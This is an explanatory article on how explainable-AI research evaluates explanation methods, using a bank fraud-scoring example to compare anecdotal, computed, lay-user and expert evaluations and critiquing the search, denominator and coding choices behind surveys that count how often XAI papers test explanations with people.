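# How often explainable AI papers test their explanations: the surveys that count evaluation methods

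## Four ways to evaluate an explanation, and what it means to count them

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that present a machine-learning model's reasoning, workings or behaviour in terms people can understand. The field exists because many of the most accurate models, such as large neural networks, use far more arithmetic than anyone can follow. Some researchers reserve "interpretability" for models simple enough to read directly and "explainability" for methods applied to an existing opaque model. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) use the two words interchangeably in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, as does much of the literature.

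An explanation method is a procedure that takes a model, and usually one of its outputs, and produces something a person can read: a heatmap, a rule, a sentence, a list of important features. Picture a bank whose model gives every transfer a fraud score between 0 and 1. One night the model gives 0.95 to an unusually large transfer, the sixth from the same account within an hour, sent from a new country at three in the morning. The explanation method returns a list: amount 0.425, frequency 0.425, location 0.05, hour 0. (For a photograph or a text, software would draw the same kind of numbers as a heatmap, with stronger colour on the pixels or words that count for more.)

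The numbers in this list are Shapley values, which come from game theory and are usually used for tabular data. The calculation starts from a typical transfer and substitutes the real features one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's value is the average change in the score when it is substituted. Suppose the bank's model follows a simple, known rule. A typical transfer scores 0.05. An unusual amount or an unusual frequency adds 0.85, but the two together add no more than either alone. A new country adds 0.05, and the hour makes no difference. Whichever of amount and frequency is substituted first then adds 0.85 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.425. People want such a list because real models don't come with a known rule, but without one it is also hard to tell whether the list is any good.

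The standard vocabulary for testing such a list comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They sorted evaluations into three levels:

- **Application-grounded evaluation** ("real humans, real tasks"): domain experts do the exact task the system is for, or a simpler or partial version of it.
- **Human-grounded evaluation** ("real humans, simplified tasks"): people, who can be lay people, do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the target application.
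- **Functionally grounded evaluation** ("no humans, proxy tasks"): researchers compute a score from some formal definition of interpretability, which stands in for the quality of the explanation.

They considered computed scores most appropriate for a class of models or regularizers that has "already been validated", for example through human-grounded experiments. (A regularizer is a term in training that pushes a model towards some property, such as using few features.) They also allowed computed scores when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical. Surveys of evaluation practice need a fourth level, below these three, for papers that only show some examples and run no test.

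### Showing three convincing cases

The inventors of the bank's explanation method could pick three flagged transfers, print the list beside each, and remark that amount and frequency are what an investigator would look at. Such anecdotal evidence consists of a few examples that look reasonable, with no systematic test. It shows readers what the output looks like and might let them notice a gross failure. But the inventors chose the three cases, possibly out of thousands, and readers can't tell what the others looked like.

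The main problem with looking at examples is that it checks only whether explanations are plausible, and a larger sample would not fix this. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does. Papers often conflate these two properties, which Nauta and colleagues call coherence and correctness.

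Suppose that, because of an accident in the training data, the bank's model has learned to flag transfers by branch code and ignore the amount. A faithful list would put the branch code first and look absurd, while a poor explanation method that favours large numbers would put the amount first and look sensible. Someone judging by appearance would pick the wrong method and also conclude that the model was sound. When a list looks absurd, the fault may lie in either the model or the explanation method, and inspecting the list cannot show which.

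This has happened with real methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) showed that some explanation methods produce heatmaps for image classifiers that look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture without any training or model. A viewer who sees an animal's outline highlighted may well take it as proof that the classifier attended to the animal.

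Expert ratings don't solve this problem either. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026), five professionals with experience in banking audit and compliance gave explanations of 20 flagged transactions an average rating of 4.3 out of 5. This is more systematic than presenting three hand-picked cases, but it still measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one.

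### Deleting the top-ranked features

Faithfulness calls for an experiment on the model. If amount and frequency really drive the score, then replacing them with typical values should bring it down. Two common versions of this test use the model's score *s*, the input *x* and the set *R* of top-ranked features:

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R*)

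A faithful list should have high comprehensiveness (the score drops sharply without the important features) and low sufficiency (the important features alone nearly reproduce the score). With amount and frequency as *R*, deleting both takes the fraud score from 0.95 to 0.10, a comprehensiveness of 0.85. Keeping only those two gives a score of 0.90, a sufficiency of 0.05, so the list does very well on both measures. The test needs no participants, runs over the bank's whole archive, and would catch the branch-code fraud described above, because that model's score would stay the same when the amount changed.

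The result depends on how one runs the test. If one deletes only the top feature, the amount, the unusual frequency keeps the score at 0.95, so comprehensiveness is zero for the same list and model. A rival list with location on top would do better, because deleting location lowers the score by 0.05. Sufficiency reverses the order, since the amount alone keeps the score at 0.90 and location alone leaves it at 0.10. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, a third accepted measure that compares the change in score a list predicts with the actual change. They conclude that choosing among the measures is not a neutral decision. If a paper reports only one favourable score, that score is therefore weaker evidence than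 it may seem.

Deletion also creates odd inputs. If the tester sets the amount to zero, the model must score a transfer of no money, which was absent from its training data, and the score may drop because the input is unfamiliar. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that, for images, the replacement values that remove information most effectively also push inputs outside the range of the training data fastest. Researchers have proposed fixes, including retraining the model without the deleted content and filling the gap with estimated values; *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists several.

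Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition would still have to be met, because even an undisputed faithfulness score would not show whether the list helps anyone. The studies that have checked are not encouraging. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight variants of Shapley values, which differ in what they substitute for a missing feature. Its 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The variant that substitutes zeros had the best average deletion score but the lowest clarity ratings. The odds of a participant finding it clear were 0.57 times the average. Across the variants, neither better deletion scores nor greater sparsity (how few features carry the weight) was associated with greater clarity or confidence. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports a similarly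 weak link for counterfactual explanations, which show what changes to the input would alter the output.

This doesn't make deletion a bad test of faithfulness, which is different from clarity. But it weakens the inference that users will benefit from an explanation because it has a good deletion score. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* that researchers often make this inference without checking it.

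### Asking lay people to predict the model's output

In a forward-simulation test, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If people learn something about the bank's model from the lists, they should get better at predicting its output.

The test is spoiled if participants see the list for the transfer they are judging, because Shapley values add up to the score and so reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a version that avoids this. In the bank example, participants first study 16 transfers with the model's verdicts but no lists, and then predict the verdicts on new transfers. They then study the original 16 again with the lists added, and predict again. The change in accuracy measures the effect of the explanations. Hase and Bansal also balanced the cases by whether the model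 was right, so that participants could not succeed by guessing the true answer.

They tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data with 32 undergraduates and found clear benefits in very few settings. LIME, a well-known method that fits a simple model around a single case, raised accuracy on the tabular data by about 11 percentage points from a baseline of 71%. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

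Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used forward simulation to test whether more faithful explanations improve understanding. They built an artificial classifier of time series, so they knew which stretch of each curve decided its class, and gave 200 people heatmaps that covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. Average accuracy in predicting the classifier's output was 69%, 62.5%, 54% and 52.5% respectively, where guessing gives 50%. Badly misplaced heatmaps clearly lowered accuracy. The results were inconclusive on whether the step from 100% to 85% mattered, and going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, so a small gain on a faithfulness metric may not help users. Prediction is also only a partial measure of understanding. Of the 23 people who saw fully correct heatmaps and predicted at least 80% of the test cases correctly, only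 12 could name the pattern the classifier used.

For the bank, a good result would show that ordinary people can get information from its lists, but not that the lists improve fraud control. The bank's staff don't need to guess the model's score, because it is already on the screen.

### Giving the list to fraud analysts

An analyst's job is to approve a transfer, block it, or escalate it to a senior colleague. An application-grounded evaluation gives analysts real transfers, some with the list and others with only the score, and measures what they decide, how long they take and how much money the bank loses. Without the score-only transfers, the researchers might credit the list with help that came from the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted to measure, as a baseline, how well explanations written by people help others do the same task.

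This is the only one of the four evaluations that directly tests whether the tool does its job, and the results can be disappointing. In the case reviews that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected, no variant reliably made decisions more accurate than showing no explanation, though several made participants more confident. The professional analysts in Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, decided no better with explanations than with the score alone. That result comes from one merchant's fraud desk and may not hold at another's.

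Helping analysts would still not show that an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking heatmaps and perform better, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. A bank that must tell a customer why it blocked a payment would need the deletion test as well as the test with analysts.

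### Counting evaluations

A counting survey is meta-research, or research on other research. Its authors search databases or conference proceedings for papers that contain chosen words, screen out the irrelevant ones, code each remaining paper by the kind of evaluation it contains, and count the codes. The coding scheme is the written set of categories and rules they use. The denominator is the set of papers from which a percentage is calculated. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search the Scopus database and narrowed the results to 253 papers with terms for human testing in the title or abstract. Three people scored each paper 1 if its authors had tested the method with humans and 0 if not. They set aside 16 papers as off topic, and 128 of the rest scored 1.

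Coding a study takes some judgment. Take the study in which five banking professionals rated explanations. One coder might classify it as application-grounded because the participants were plausible users, while another might classify it as human-grounded because rating explanations is not the professionals' job.

Most surveys of XAI don count how often papers use each kind of evaluation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), for instance, explains how one family of methods works and defines the tests that apply to it, but doesn't count the papers that run them. A meta-analysis would pool effect sizes, for example by estimating the average gain in accuracy across user studies. A counting survey gives a careful trial that found no benefit the same weight as a sloppy one that found a large benefit. Its total measures how often researchers test their explanations in a given way, not whether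 the explanations work.

Papers on explanation methods rely mainly on examples and computed metrics, and only a minority include a study with people. Nauta and colleagues found such studies in 22% of the 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that they coded. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who used a language model to code 617 papers from 2023 and 2024, found them in 11%. In about 5% of the papers that Nauta and colleagues coded, domain experts used the explanations in a real application.

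## Collecting the papers and choosing the denominator

Suh and colleagues put the share of XAI papers that test explanations with people at 0.7%, Moshkovitz and colleagues at 11%, and Nauta and colleagues at 22%. Much of the difference comes from how each team collected its papers. A team has to decide which sources and years to cover, which words to search for, which part of each paper to search, and whether to count papers that only apply someone else's method. Each decision can change the percentage even if researchers test their explanations just as often.

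### Five decisions that move the percentage

A team can take its papers from a few chosen conferences or from a database that covers thousands of journals and conferences. A few conferences yield few enough papers to read in full, but research communities have different habits. Moshkovitz and colleagues drew their 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They note that user studies are more common in human-computer interaction (HCI), whose venues they left out. Suppose someone added 100 HCI papers to their set and 60 of those had user studies (both numbers are invented). The share with user studies would rise from 11% to about 18%, even though machine-learning researchers had not changed their practices. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, covers both communities through nine venues, including NeurIPS and the HCI conference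 CHI. A database also covers medical, engineering and business journals, but it can return more records than anyone has time to read, so teams may be tempted to run a second word search instead of reading them.

The search words determine which papers are counted. Moshkovitz and colleagues searched abstracts for "interpretability" as well as "explainability" to include work on mechanistic interpretability, which analyses the computations inside a network. Including this work can't have lowered the percentage of papers with user studies by much, even though its aim is often scientific understanding rather than help for a user. These papers made up 19% of the set, and even if none of them had a user study, removing them all would only raise the share from 11% to 13.6%. Searching for "transparency" is riskier, because lawyers and policy researchers also write about AI transparency, and many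 of their papers contain no explanation method to test.

Search terms for the evaluation itself have a much larger effect. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) combined XAI terms with words such as "user", "end user" and "developer", and kept only the 220 papers that reported a user study. Such a collection can show how researchers run user studies but not how common those studies are, because every paper in it has one.

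Searching only titles and abstracts excludes passing mentions, such as a promise to run a user study in future. It also misses papers that include a user study but don't mention it in the abstract, which is most likely when the study is a small part of the paper. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies on saliency maps (heatmaps), found that the user study was an add-on to a technical innovation in 27 of the 52 publications it covered. Scopus's help page, *How can I best use the Advanced search?*, lists one field code for titles and abstracts and another that adds keywords. A search with the narrower code misses any paper that has "explainable AI" only among its keywords.

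The years a survey covers mainly affect its totals, because the field has grown so fast. Of Peters and Carman's 220 papers, one dates from 2013, 46 from 2020 and 84 from 2021, and another 60 appeared in the first seven months of 2022. A search that stops in 2020 will therefore find far fewer user studies than one that stops two years later. Percentages change less, because the number of papers without user studies has grown too. But a percentage for "the last decade" mostly reflects papers from its last few years.

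Another choice is whether to count papers that introduce no method of their own. A bank that runs Shapley values on its fraud model and publishes the results, for example, may have seen no need to test a method that other people invented, so counting many such papers will probably lower the percentage. Arguably they belong in the count anyway, because a test with the intended users would be informative when a method is put to a new use. Nauta and colleagues collected 361 papers that introduced, applied or evaluated a method, but calculated their 22% only from the 312 that introduced one. This restriction can exclude papers whose whole purpose is to test existing explanations on people. The user study was the main contribution in 25 of the 52 saliency-map publications.

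### From 18,254 records to 128

Suh and colleagues asked how many of the XAI papers that "claim human explainability" support that claim with evidence. Over three months, they and the librarian refined two Scopus searches. The first finds papers whose titles or abstracts contain "XAI", or a form of "explainable", "understandable", "interpretable" or "transparent" within one word of "AI", "artificial intelligence", "ML" or "machine learning". It keeps only records in English and excludes review articles and anything with "review", "survey" or "overview" in its title. The title rule would also exclude surveys of people, such as a study called "A survey of radiologists' views on explainable AI". The search returned 18,254 records, including preprints.

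The second search also requires "human", "human-subject", "user" or "end-user" to come just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Only 253 of the 18,254 records met this condition, and the team read only those.

The three scorers all had a background in XAI and settled disagreements together. They gave a paper 1 if it included a test with people and 0 if it did not, a rule they took from a small 2017 survey by Miller and colleagues. The 16 off-topic papers were reviews of the field, philosophical arguments, and summaries of a graduate student's several papers. Excluding them left 237 papers, of which 128 scored 1 and 109 scored 0.

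Papers scored 0 for several reasons. Some authors called their model explainable by design and concluded that it needed no experiment. Others proposed a framework or an evaluation method but never tried it on anyone. A third group used data from people to train the system, such as past corrections by a bank's analysts, but did not ask people to evaluate the result. A fourth group compared explanations with human annotations, for example by checking whether the top-ranked features were the ones analysts had marked as suspicious. Scoring this last group as 0 is strict but sensible, because a computed match with annotations measures plausibility without anyone using the explanation.

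Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives the 0.7%, while dividing it by 237 gives 54%. The second figure arguably fits the team's question better, since they label the 253 papers as the ones with "claims about humans". The first search required only a phrase such as "interpretable machine learning" or "AI transparency".

The published numbers contain some small errors. Suh and colleagues give the 54% correctly in their results but write 56% in the discussion. Their 13,839 published papers and 4,394 preprints add up to 18,233, which is 21 short of the total. They say the records come from the last decade and leave out workshop papers, but the printed search has no year limit and no term to exclude workshop papers. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team is based, gives 126 validated papers instead of 128 in its news item about the work. None of this would noticeably change the 0.7%.

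The team read none of the 18,001 papers that lacked the required phrases, and all 128 validated papers came from the other 253. This makes it a more serious error to state that, of every 1,000 XAI papers that do not explicitly mention humans, fewer than eight provide a human evaluation. In its news item, the laboratory changed this to "approximately 1,000 papers that never mention humans at all", of which less than a dozen offer any validation.

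### What the second search misses

In Scopus's notation the condition on the human-testing words is PRE/1. According to the University of Oulu's *Proximity operators*, this means that the words must appear in the given order with at most one other word between them. Scopus matches plurals automatically, but it does not supply synonyms. Some common ways to describe a test with people therefore match and others do not:

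| Wording in the title or abstract | Match? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "human evaluation" | yes | "human" comes directly before a form of "evaluate" |
| "user feedback" | yes | it matches even if the feedback only served to train the model |
| "user study" | no | "study" is not on the list |
| "evaluation with users" | no | the words come in the wrong order |
| "experiment with 40 radiologists" | no | neither "human" nor "user" appears |

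The omission of "study" is the most damaging, because "user study" is the field's ordinary name for an evaluation with people. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people make better decisions with an AI that is as accurate as they are. The explanations didn't improve the decisions, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The abstract contains "explainable AI" and "user studies" but none of the required pairs of words. If Scopus lists the paper, the first search finds it, the second misses it, and it is counted as having done no testing with people.

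Reading the 253 papers could not reveal this problem. About half of them contained a human test, which is a measure of the search's precision, the share of returned papers that are relevant. The 0.7% depends on the search's recall, the share of all relevant papers that it finds. Estimating recall requires checking papers the search did not return. Raising precision usually lowers recall. Nora Smith, the librarian, explained in the laboratory's news item that she wanted a search "without too many irrelevant hits". Narrow search phrases reduce irrelevant hits, but they also miss relevant papers.

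Suh told the laboratory that the team had expected 30% or 40% of papers to report human validation. The share they found was more than 40 times lower, which is some reason to suspect the result and to check the search first.

### The 18,001 unread papers

The team's observations are compatible with almost any percentage. The share is 0.7% if none of the 18,001 unread papers tested their explanations with people, and 99.3% if all of them did. Nobody believes the higher figure, but the reasons for rejecting it come from other surveys and general knowledge of the field. The title's "fewer than 1%" is correct only if the true share is very close to the bottom of this range, because 55 user studies among the unread papers would push it above 1%.

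Suh and colleagues respond to possible doubts about their search by noting that even if it were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested with humans. That would still be a low figure for a field meant to make models understandable to people. But the factor of ten is a guess, and their data don't rule out a larger one. If user studies were as common among the 18,254 records as in Moshkovitz and colleagues' conference papers, the error would be nearly sixteenfold. At Nauta and colleagues' rate, it would be more than thirtyfold. Those teams looked at other kinds of papers, so their rates may not carry over, but they make a factor above ten quite conceivable. The reply therefore supports the general worry that researchers test too rarely with people, but not the specific number in the paper's title.

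The denominator is also flawed because it includes papers with no explanation method to test. To adjust for this, Suh and colleagues assumed that the off-topic share among the 253 papers they read, about 6%, held for the whole collection, and still got roughly 0.7%. But a paper whose abstract mentions "user evaluation" is more likely to present a method than a random paper about AI transparency, so 6% is probably too low for the rest. If more than about 30% of the unread papers were off topic, the 0.7% figure would rise above 1% even if no more user studies were found. They also concede that some scientists use explanations to discover how a natural system works and may need no broader test with people. They suppose that such papers are a small minority but did not count them.

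A modest amount of extra reading would settle much of this. Here is an invented example. The team draws 200 of the 18,001 unread papers at random, reads them in full, and finds user studies in 10, or 5%. Scaled up, this suggests about 900 user studies among the unread papers. With the 128 already known, the corrected share is

(128 + 18,001 × 10/200) / 18,254 ≈ 1,028 / 18,254 ≈ 5.6%.

The published figure would then be too low by a factor of eight, and the recall of the second search would be 128 out of 1,028, or about 12%. A sample of 200 gives only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.4% to 9.5%, but even the low end is well above 1%. The same 200 papers would also help correct the denominator. If 60 of them were off topic (another invented number), about 12,840 relevant papers would remain in the whole collection, and the estimate would rise to 8%.

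If the 200 papers instead contained no user study, that would support the claim in Suh and colleagues' title but not establish it. By a rule of thumb, when a random sample of *n* papers contains no cases, the true rate could be as high as 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Here that is 1.5% of the unread papers, or 270 user studies, which would put the overall share at up to 2.2%. To support "fewer than 1%" at this level of confidence, the team would have to read about 1,000 of the unread papers without finding a user study.

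### Comparing the 128 with other searches

Nobody has published such a sample, but other teams have collected XAI user studies, and their totals can serve as a check once we account for differences in what each team searched. Peters and Carman used 15 phrases for the field, ten of which would also satisfy Suh and colleagues' first search, including obvious ones such as "explainable AI" and "XAI". They stopped at July 2022, while Suh and colleagues set no end date and searched later. But Peters and Carman added two sources, Web of Science and arXiv, and did not require a paper to propose a new method. They left out studies with five or fewer participants, whereas Suh and colleagues accepted papers with only two or three domain experts.

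Peters and Carman covered a shorter period and required a minimum sample size, but they still found 220 papers with user studies, while Suh and colleagues found 128. Even if all 128 were among the 220, Suh and colleagues' count would be missing 92 papers. The number missing is probably higher, because some of the 128 presumably appeared after July 2022. Some of the missing papers may be outside Scopus or use other words for the field, but if 55 of them are among the 18,001 unread records, the title of Suh and colleagues' paper is wrong.

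A larger collection supports the same conclusion. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies. Its abstract doesn't give the databases or years covered, so the comparison is looser, but the publication dates suggest that both teams could draw on much the same literature. Suh and colleagues published in April 2025 and Pičulin and colleagues in July. At least 479 of the 607 papers cannot be among the 128, and if as few as one in eight of those 479 are among the unread records, the share exceeds 1%. Dividing 607 by 18,254 gives 3.3%, but this is not a valid correction, because some of the 607 papers may lie outside the 18,254 records and the 607 may themselves be incomplete.

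The saliency-map review adds a smaller piece of evidence. It found 52 publications with user studies of this one type of explanation, and it would be surprising if all the other types together had produced only about 80 more.

So the true share among the 18,254 records is very probably above 1%, though how far above is unknown. The figures of 11% and 22%, from teams that did not use evaluation words to select papers, still support the view that most XAI papers involve no test with people, and are better to cite for it.

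One could also estimate the recall of Suh and colleagues' second search without reading any new papers, because Peters and Carman have put their list of 220 user studies online. One would run both Scopus searches, see which of the 220 the first returns, and count how many of those the second also returns. This would probably overestimate the search's recall, because Peters and Carman themselves looked for words such as "user" and will have missed some papers that mention only clinicians or participants. Their database search found at most 94% of the relevant papers, since following up frequently cited papers in the studies they had selected turned up 14 that it had missed.

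### Reporting a denominator that others can reuse

Peters and Carman's paper is a good model for reporting a search. They print the full search string for each database, name the month in which they searched, and give the number of papers at every stage: 2,523 results, 1,988 after they removed duplicates, 206 after screening, and 220 with the 14 late additions. This lets a reader check details that a summary would leave out. For instance, their Scopus string lists 2012 and 2016 to 2022 but omits 2013 to 2015, although the stated period includes those years. Scopus may have returned nothing for them, but a reader who wants to extend the count knows to check.

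Suh and colleagues deserve credit for the same openness. They printed both strings and invited others to refine them. Readers can see that "study" was missing only because the paper included the second string.

The same search string can return different results later, because databases add records, including old ones, and sometimes change how they process a query. According to the University of Galway's *Scopus search issue*, a library notice, Scopus planned to change, between late 2025 and early 2026, the order in which it applies operators such as AND and OR. A string without enough brackets could return a different set of papers after the change. To guard against such problems, authors can bracket every group of alternatives, as Suh and colleagues did, and can also record the date of the search and save the list of records it returned.

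The headline should also make clear which papers somebody read. For Suh and colleagues' count, an accurate version would be:

Of 18,254 English-language Scopus records that matched a search for XAI, 253 also matched a search for human evaluation. Three people read these 253 papers and found that 128 included a test with people. Nobody read the other 18,001, so 128 is a minimum for the full set.

This is less striking than "fewer than 1%", but another team could build on it by sampling the unread papers. It also helps if the authors publish a row for every paper with its venue, year, the part of the text they read, and whether the paper introduces, applies or only evaluates a method. A later team that disagrees about which papers belong in the denominator can then recalculate the percentage without repeating the search.

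## Coding papers by hand

Once a team has chosen its papers, people have to read them and decide what kind of evaluation each one contains. Nauta and colleagues are a good example because they published most of their rules and an online list of the 312 papers behind their main percentages. Their rules leave some cases open and differ from those of Suh and colleagues in ways that affect what the two teams' percentages mean.

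### From 606 titles to 312 papers

On 4 May 2021, Nauta and colleagues searched DBLP, a computer science bibliography, for titles containing a word that begins with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They covered 2014 to 2020 and twelve leading conferences: AAAI and IJCAI for general AI; NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for machine learning; CVPR and ICCV for computer vision; ACL for language; and KDD, ICDM, WWW and SIGIR for data mining, the web and information retrieval.

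The search returned 606 papers. The team removed 112 companion papers, such as workshop papers, tutorials, demonstrations and extended abstracts, which left 494. They kept only original work that introduces, applies or evaluates a method for explaining a machine-learning model. This removed another 133 papers, including those that used "explain" or "interpret" in another sense and those that explained a dataset rather than a model. Of the remaining 361, 312 introduced a method and 49 only applied or evaluated existing ones.

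They searched only titles because searching abstracts for a word as common as "explain" returned too many irrelevant papers. They knew that this would miss some relevant ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (NeurIPS 2018), for example, is one of the best-known papers on testing explanations, but its title contains none of the three word stems. The search would also miss papers whose titles name only a technique, such as "feature attribution".

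It is doubtful that Nauta and colleagues' results extend to the XAI literature as a whole, although they consider their selection representative enough. None of the twelve conferences is on human-computer interaction or medicine, and the results varied a lot even among the twelve. At the more application-oriented conferences, roughly half of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, compared with 20% to 30% at the more theoretical ones. The share of papers with user studies also varied widely between conferences, but without a clear pattern.

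### What the coders recorded

The coders read only the main text of each paper, not the appendices or supplementary material, and looked only for tests of the explanations. Suppose the bank's data scientists write a paper about their feature lists. They report the fraud model's accuracy and the time it takes to compute a list, print three example transfers, run a deletion test on 10,000 transfers, and have 30 students predict the model's verdicts. Nauta and colleagues would ignore the accuracy, because it describes the model, and the computing time, because it is unrelated to how good a list is. They would also ignore a passage that uses the lists to check whether the model discriminates against some customers, because it doesn't test the lists.

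A coder then decides whether the remaining evidence is exclusively anecdotal. If the scientists had stopped after the three transfers, it would be, and the coding would end. Because they also ran tests, the coder briefly describes each one, marks it as quantitative or qualitative, and notes whether it involved people. Both the deletion test and the test with students are quantitative, but only the one with students involved people, and the coder marks it as human-grounded rather than application-grounded.

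Finally, the coder records which property of the explanation each test measures, using a list of twelve that includes correctness (faithfulness), coherence (plausibility) and compactness (size). This step takes more judgment than the others. If the scientists delete the features one by one in ranked order and track the drop in the score, the test mainly measures correctness. If they delete all the top-ranked features at once, as in the comprehensiveness score, Nauta and colleagues file the test under output-completeness, which covers whether the listed features are enough to account for the model's output. Many researchers call both of these faithfulness tests, so the papers coded under correctness are only some of the papers that ran a faithfulness test.

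### Why the results add up to more than 100%

These are the main results for the 312 papers. Nauta and colleagues give most of them as percentages, so some of the numbers of papers are approximate:

| Evaluation | Papers | Share of the 312 |
|---|---|---|
| Only anecdotal evidence | about 103 | 33% |
| Quantitative evaluation | 181 | 58% |
| User study | about 69 | 22% |
| User study with domain experts | about 16 | 5% |

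The first three shares add up to 113% because a paper can have both a quantitative evaluation and a user study. The bank's paper, for example, would count in both the 58% and the 22%. A paper with only anecdotal evidence has, by definition, neither. About 209 papers had more than anecdotal evidence, but the 181 with a quantitative evaluation and the 69 with a user study add up to 250, so at least 41 papers had both.

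By the same subtraction, about 28 papers, or 9%, had more than anecdotal evidence but no quantitative evaluation. Some of these probably had a user study without numbers, such as interviews. Others may have relied on mathematical argument, which Nauta and colleagues mention authors offering instead of a measurement.

The 58% appears to include papers without a computed metric, because Nauta and colleagues also call a user study quantitative if it produces numbers. If all 69 papers with a user study got their only numbers from participants, just 112 papers would have a computed metric. The share of papers with a computed metric is therefore between 36% and 58%, and the published totals don't narrow it further.

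Most of the 181 papers measured only one or two properties: 73 measured one, 56 two, 33 three, 16 four, and three measured five or six. These counts depend on how many properties quality is divided into. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorted the metrics from 362 publications under seven properties. With so few categories, more of the 181 papers would probably have been counted as measuring only one.

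When authors measured a single property, it was often plausibility. A common method is to compare the explanation with an answer that people have marked in advance, for instance by checking whether a heatmap falls inside the box an annotator drew around the animal in a photograph. Nauta and colleagues list about 60 papers that made such a comparison, and about 30 that deleted or added features step by step. Like looking at examples, this comparison cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, so a sizeable part of the 58% only automatically checked whether the explanation looks right.

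In about 27 of the collection's 361 papers, people rated explanations for qualities such as usefulness or trust, and in a dozen they chose the best of several explanations. In about 24, people predicted the model's output, which at least measures what they learned.

### The misquoted 23%

Nauta and colleagues write that 22% of the 312 papers had a user study, "of which 23% evaluated with domain experts". The 23% refers to the roughly 69 papers with user studies, so about 16 papers, or 5% of the 312, evaluated with domain experts.

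*An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024), a guiding review for researchers planning user studies, drops the "of which" and gives the figure as 23% of the research. This makes tests with experts look more than four times as common as they were. Readers can spot the mistake from the review alone, because it gives 22% for evaluations with human subjects and 23% for evaluations with domain experts. Experts are human subjects, so the second figure cannot be larger if both are shares of the same papers.

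The same sentence in the review has another error. It omits the word "only" when it gives 33% as the share of research evaluated with anecdotal evidence. Many papers with metrics or user studies also print a few examples, as the bank's scientists did, so the share with some anecdotal evidence, which Nauta and colleagues did not count, must be higher than 33%.

Suh and colleagues paraphrase the 22% as one in five papers that "evaluated with actual users". This is understandable because Nauta and colleagues write in their own abstract that one in five papers evaluate "with users". But in about three quarters of the papers with user studies, the participants were lay people, who would seldom use a system built for doctors or fraud analysts.

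The coding scheme has no category for a study in which experts do a simplified task. If the coders classified studies by who took part, some of the 16 papers behind the correct figure of 5% may not have tested the explanations in real work. A safe way to cite the result is to say that about 5% of 312 papers introducing an explanation method at twelve computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 had a user study with domain experts.

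### Four hard cases

Most papers are easy to code, but a few kinds come up again and again and can go either way. Nauta and colleagues and Suh and colleagues would treat four of them like this:

| Case | Nauta and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A model that is interpretable by design, with no test of the explanations | no user study, but possibly a quantitative evaluation | 0 |
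| A comparison with labels that people made | quantitative evaluation, no user study | 0 |
| A user study that appears only in the appendix | no user study | probably 1, if the search finds the paper |
| Three co-authors rate some examples | no clear rule | probably 1 |

**Interpretable by design.** Suppose the bank replaces its neural network with twelve rules, such as "flag any transfer over 5,000 euros to a new country". The developers publish the rules and their accuracy, remark that anyone can read them, and test nothing else. Suh and colleagues would score the paper 0. Nauta and colleagues would not record a user study, but they might well record a quantitative evaluation. They normally disregard a model's accuracy, but when the model is its own explanation, they count accuracy as a measure of output-completeness. The paper would then belong to the 58%, although nobody had checked whether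 an analyst can follow twelve rules at once.

The exception is hard to defend, because accuracy measures how well the rules catch fraud, not how well they explain anything. But it has a limited effect on the total. About 13% of the 312 papers, or 40, presented a model of this kind, and even if all 40 counted as quantitative only because of their accuracy, the correct share would still be about 45%. Nauta and colleagues themselves cite reasons not to take such models on trust. A set of rules can grow too large for anyone to understand, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest holding models that are interpretable by design to the same standards as other explanation methods.

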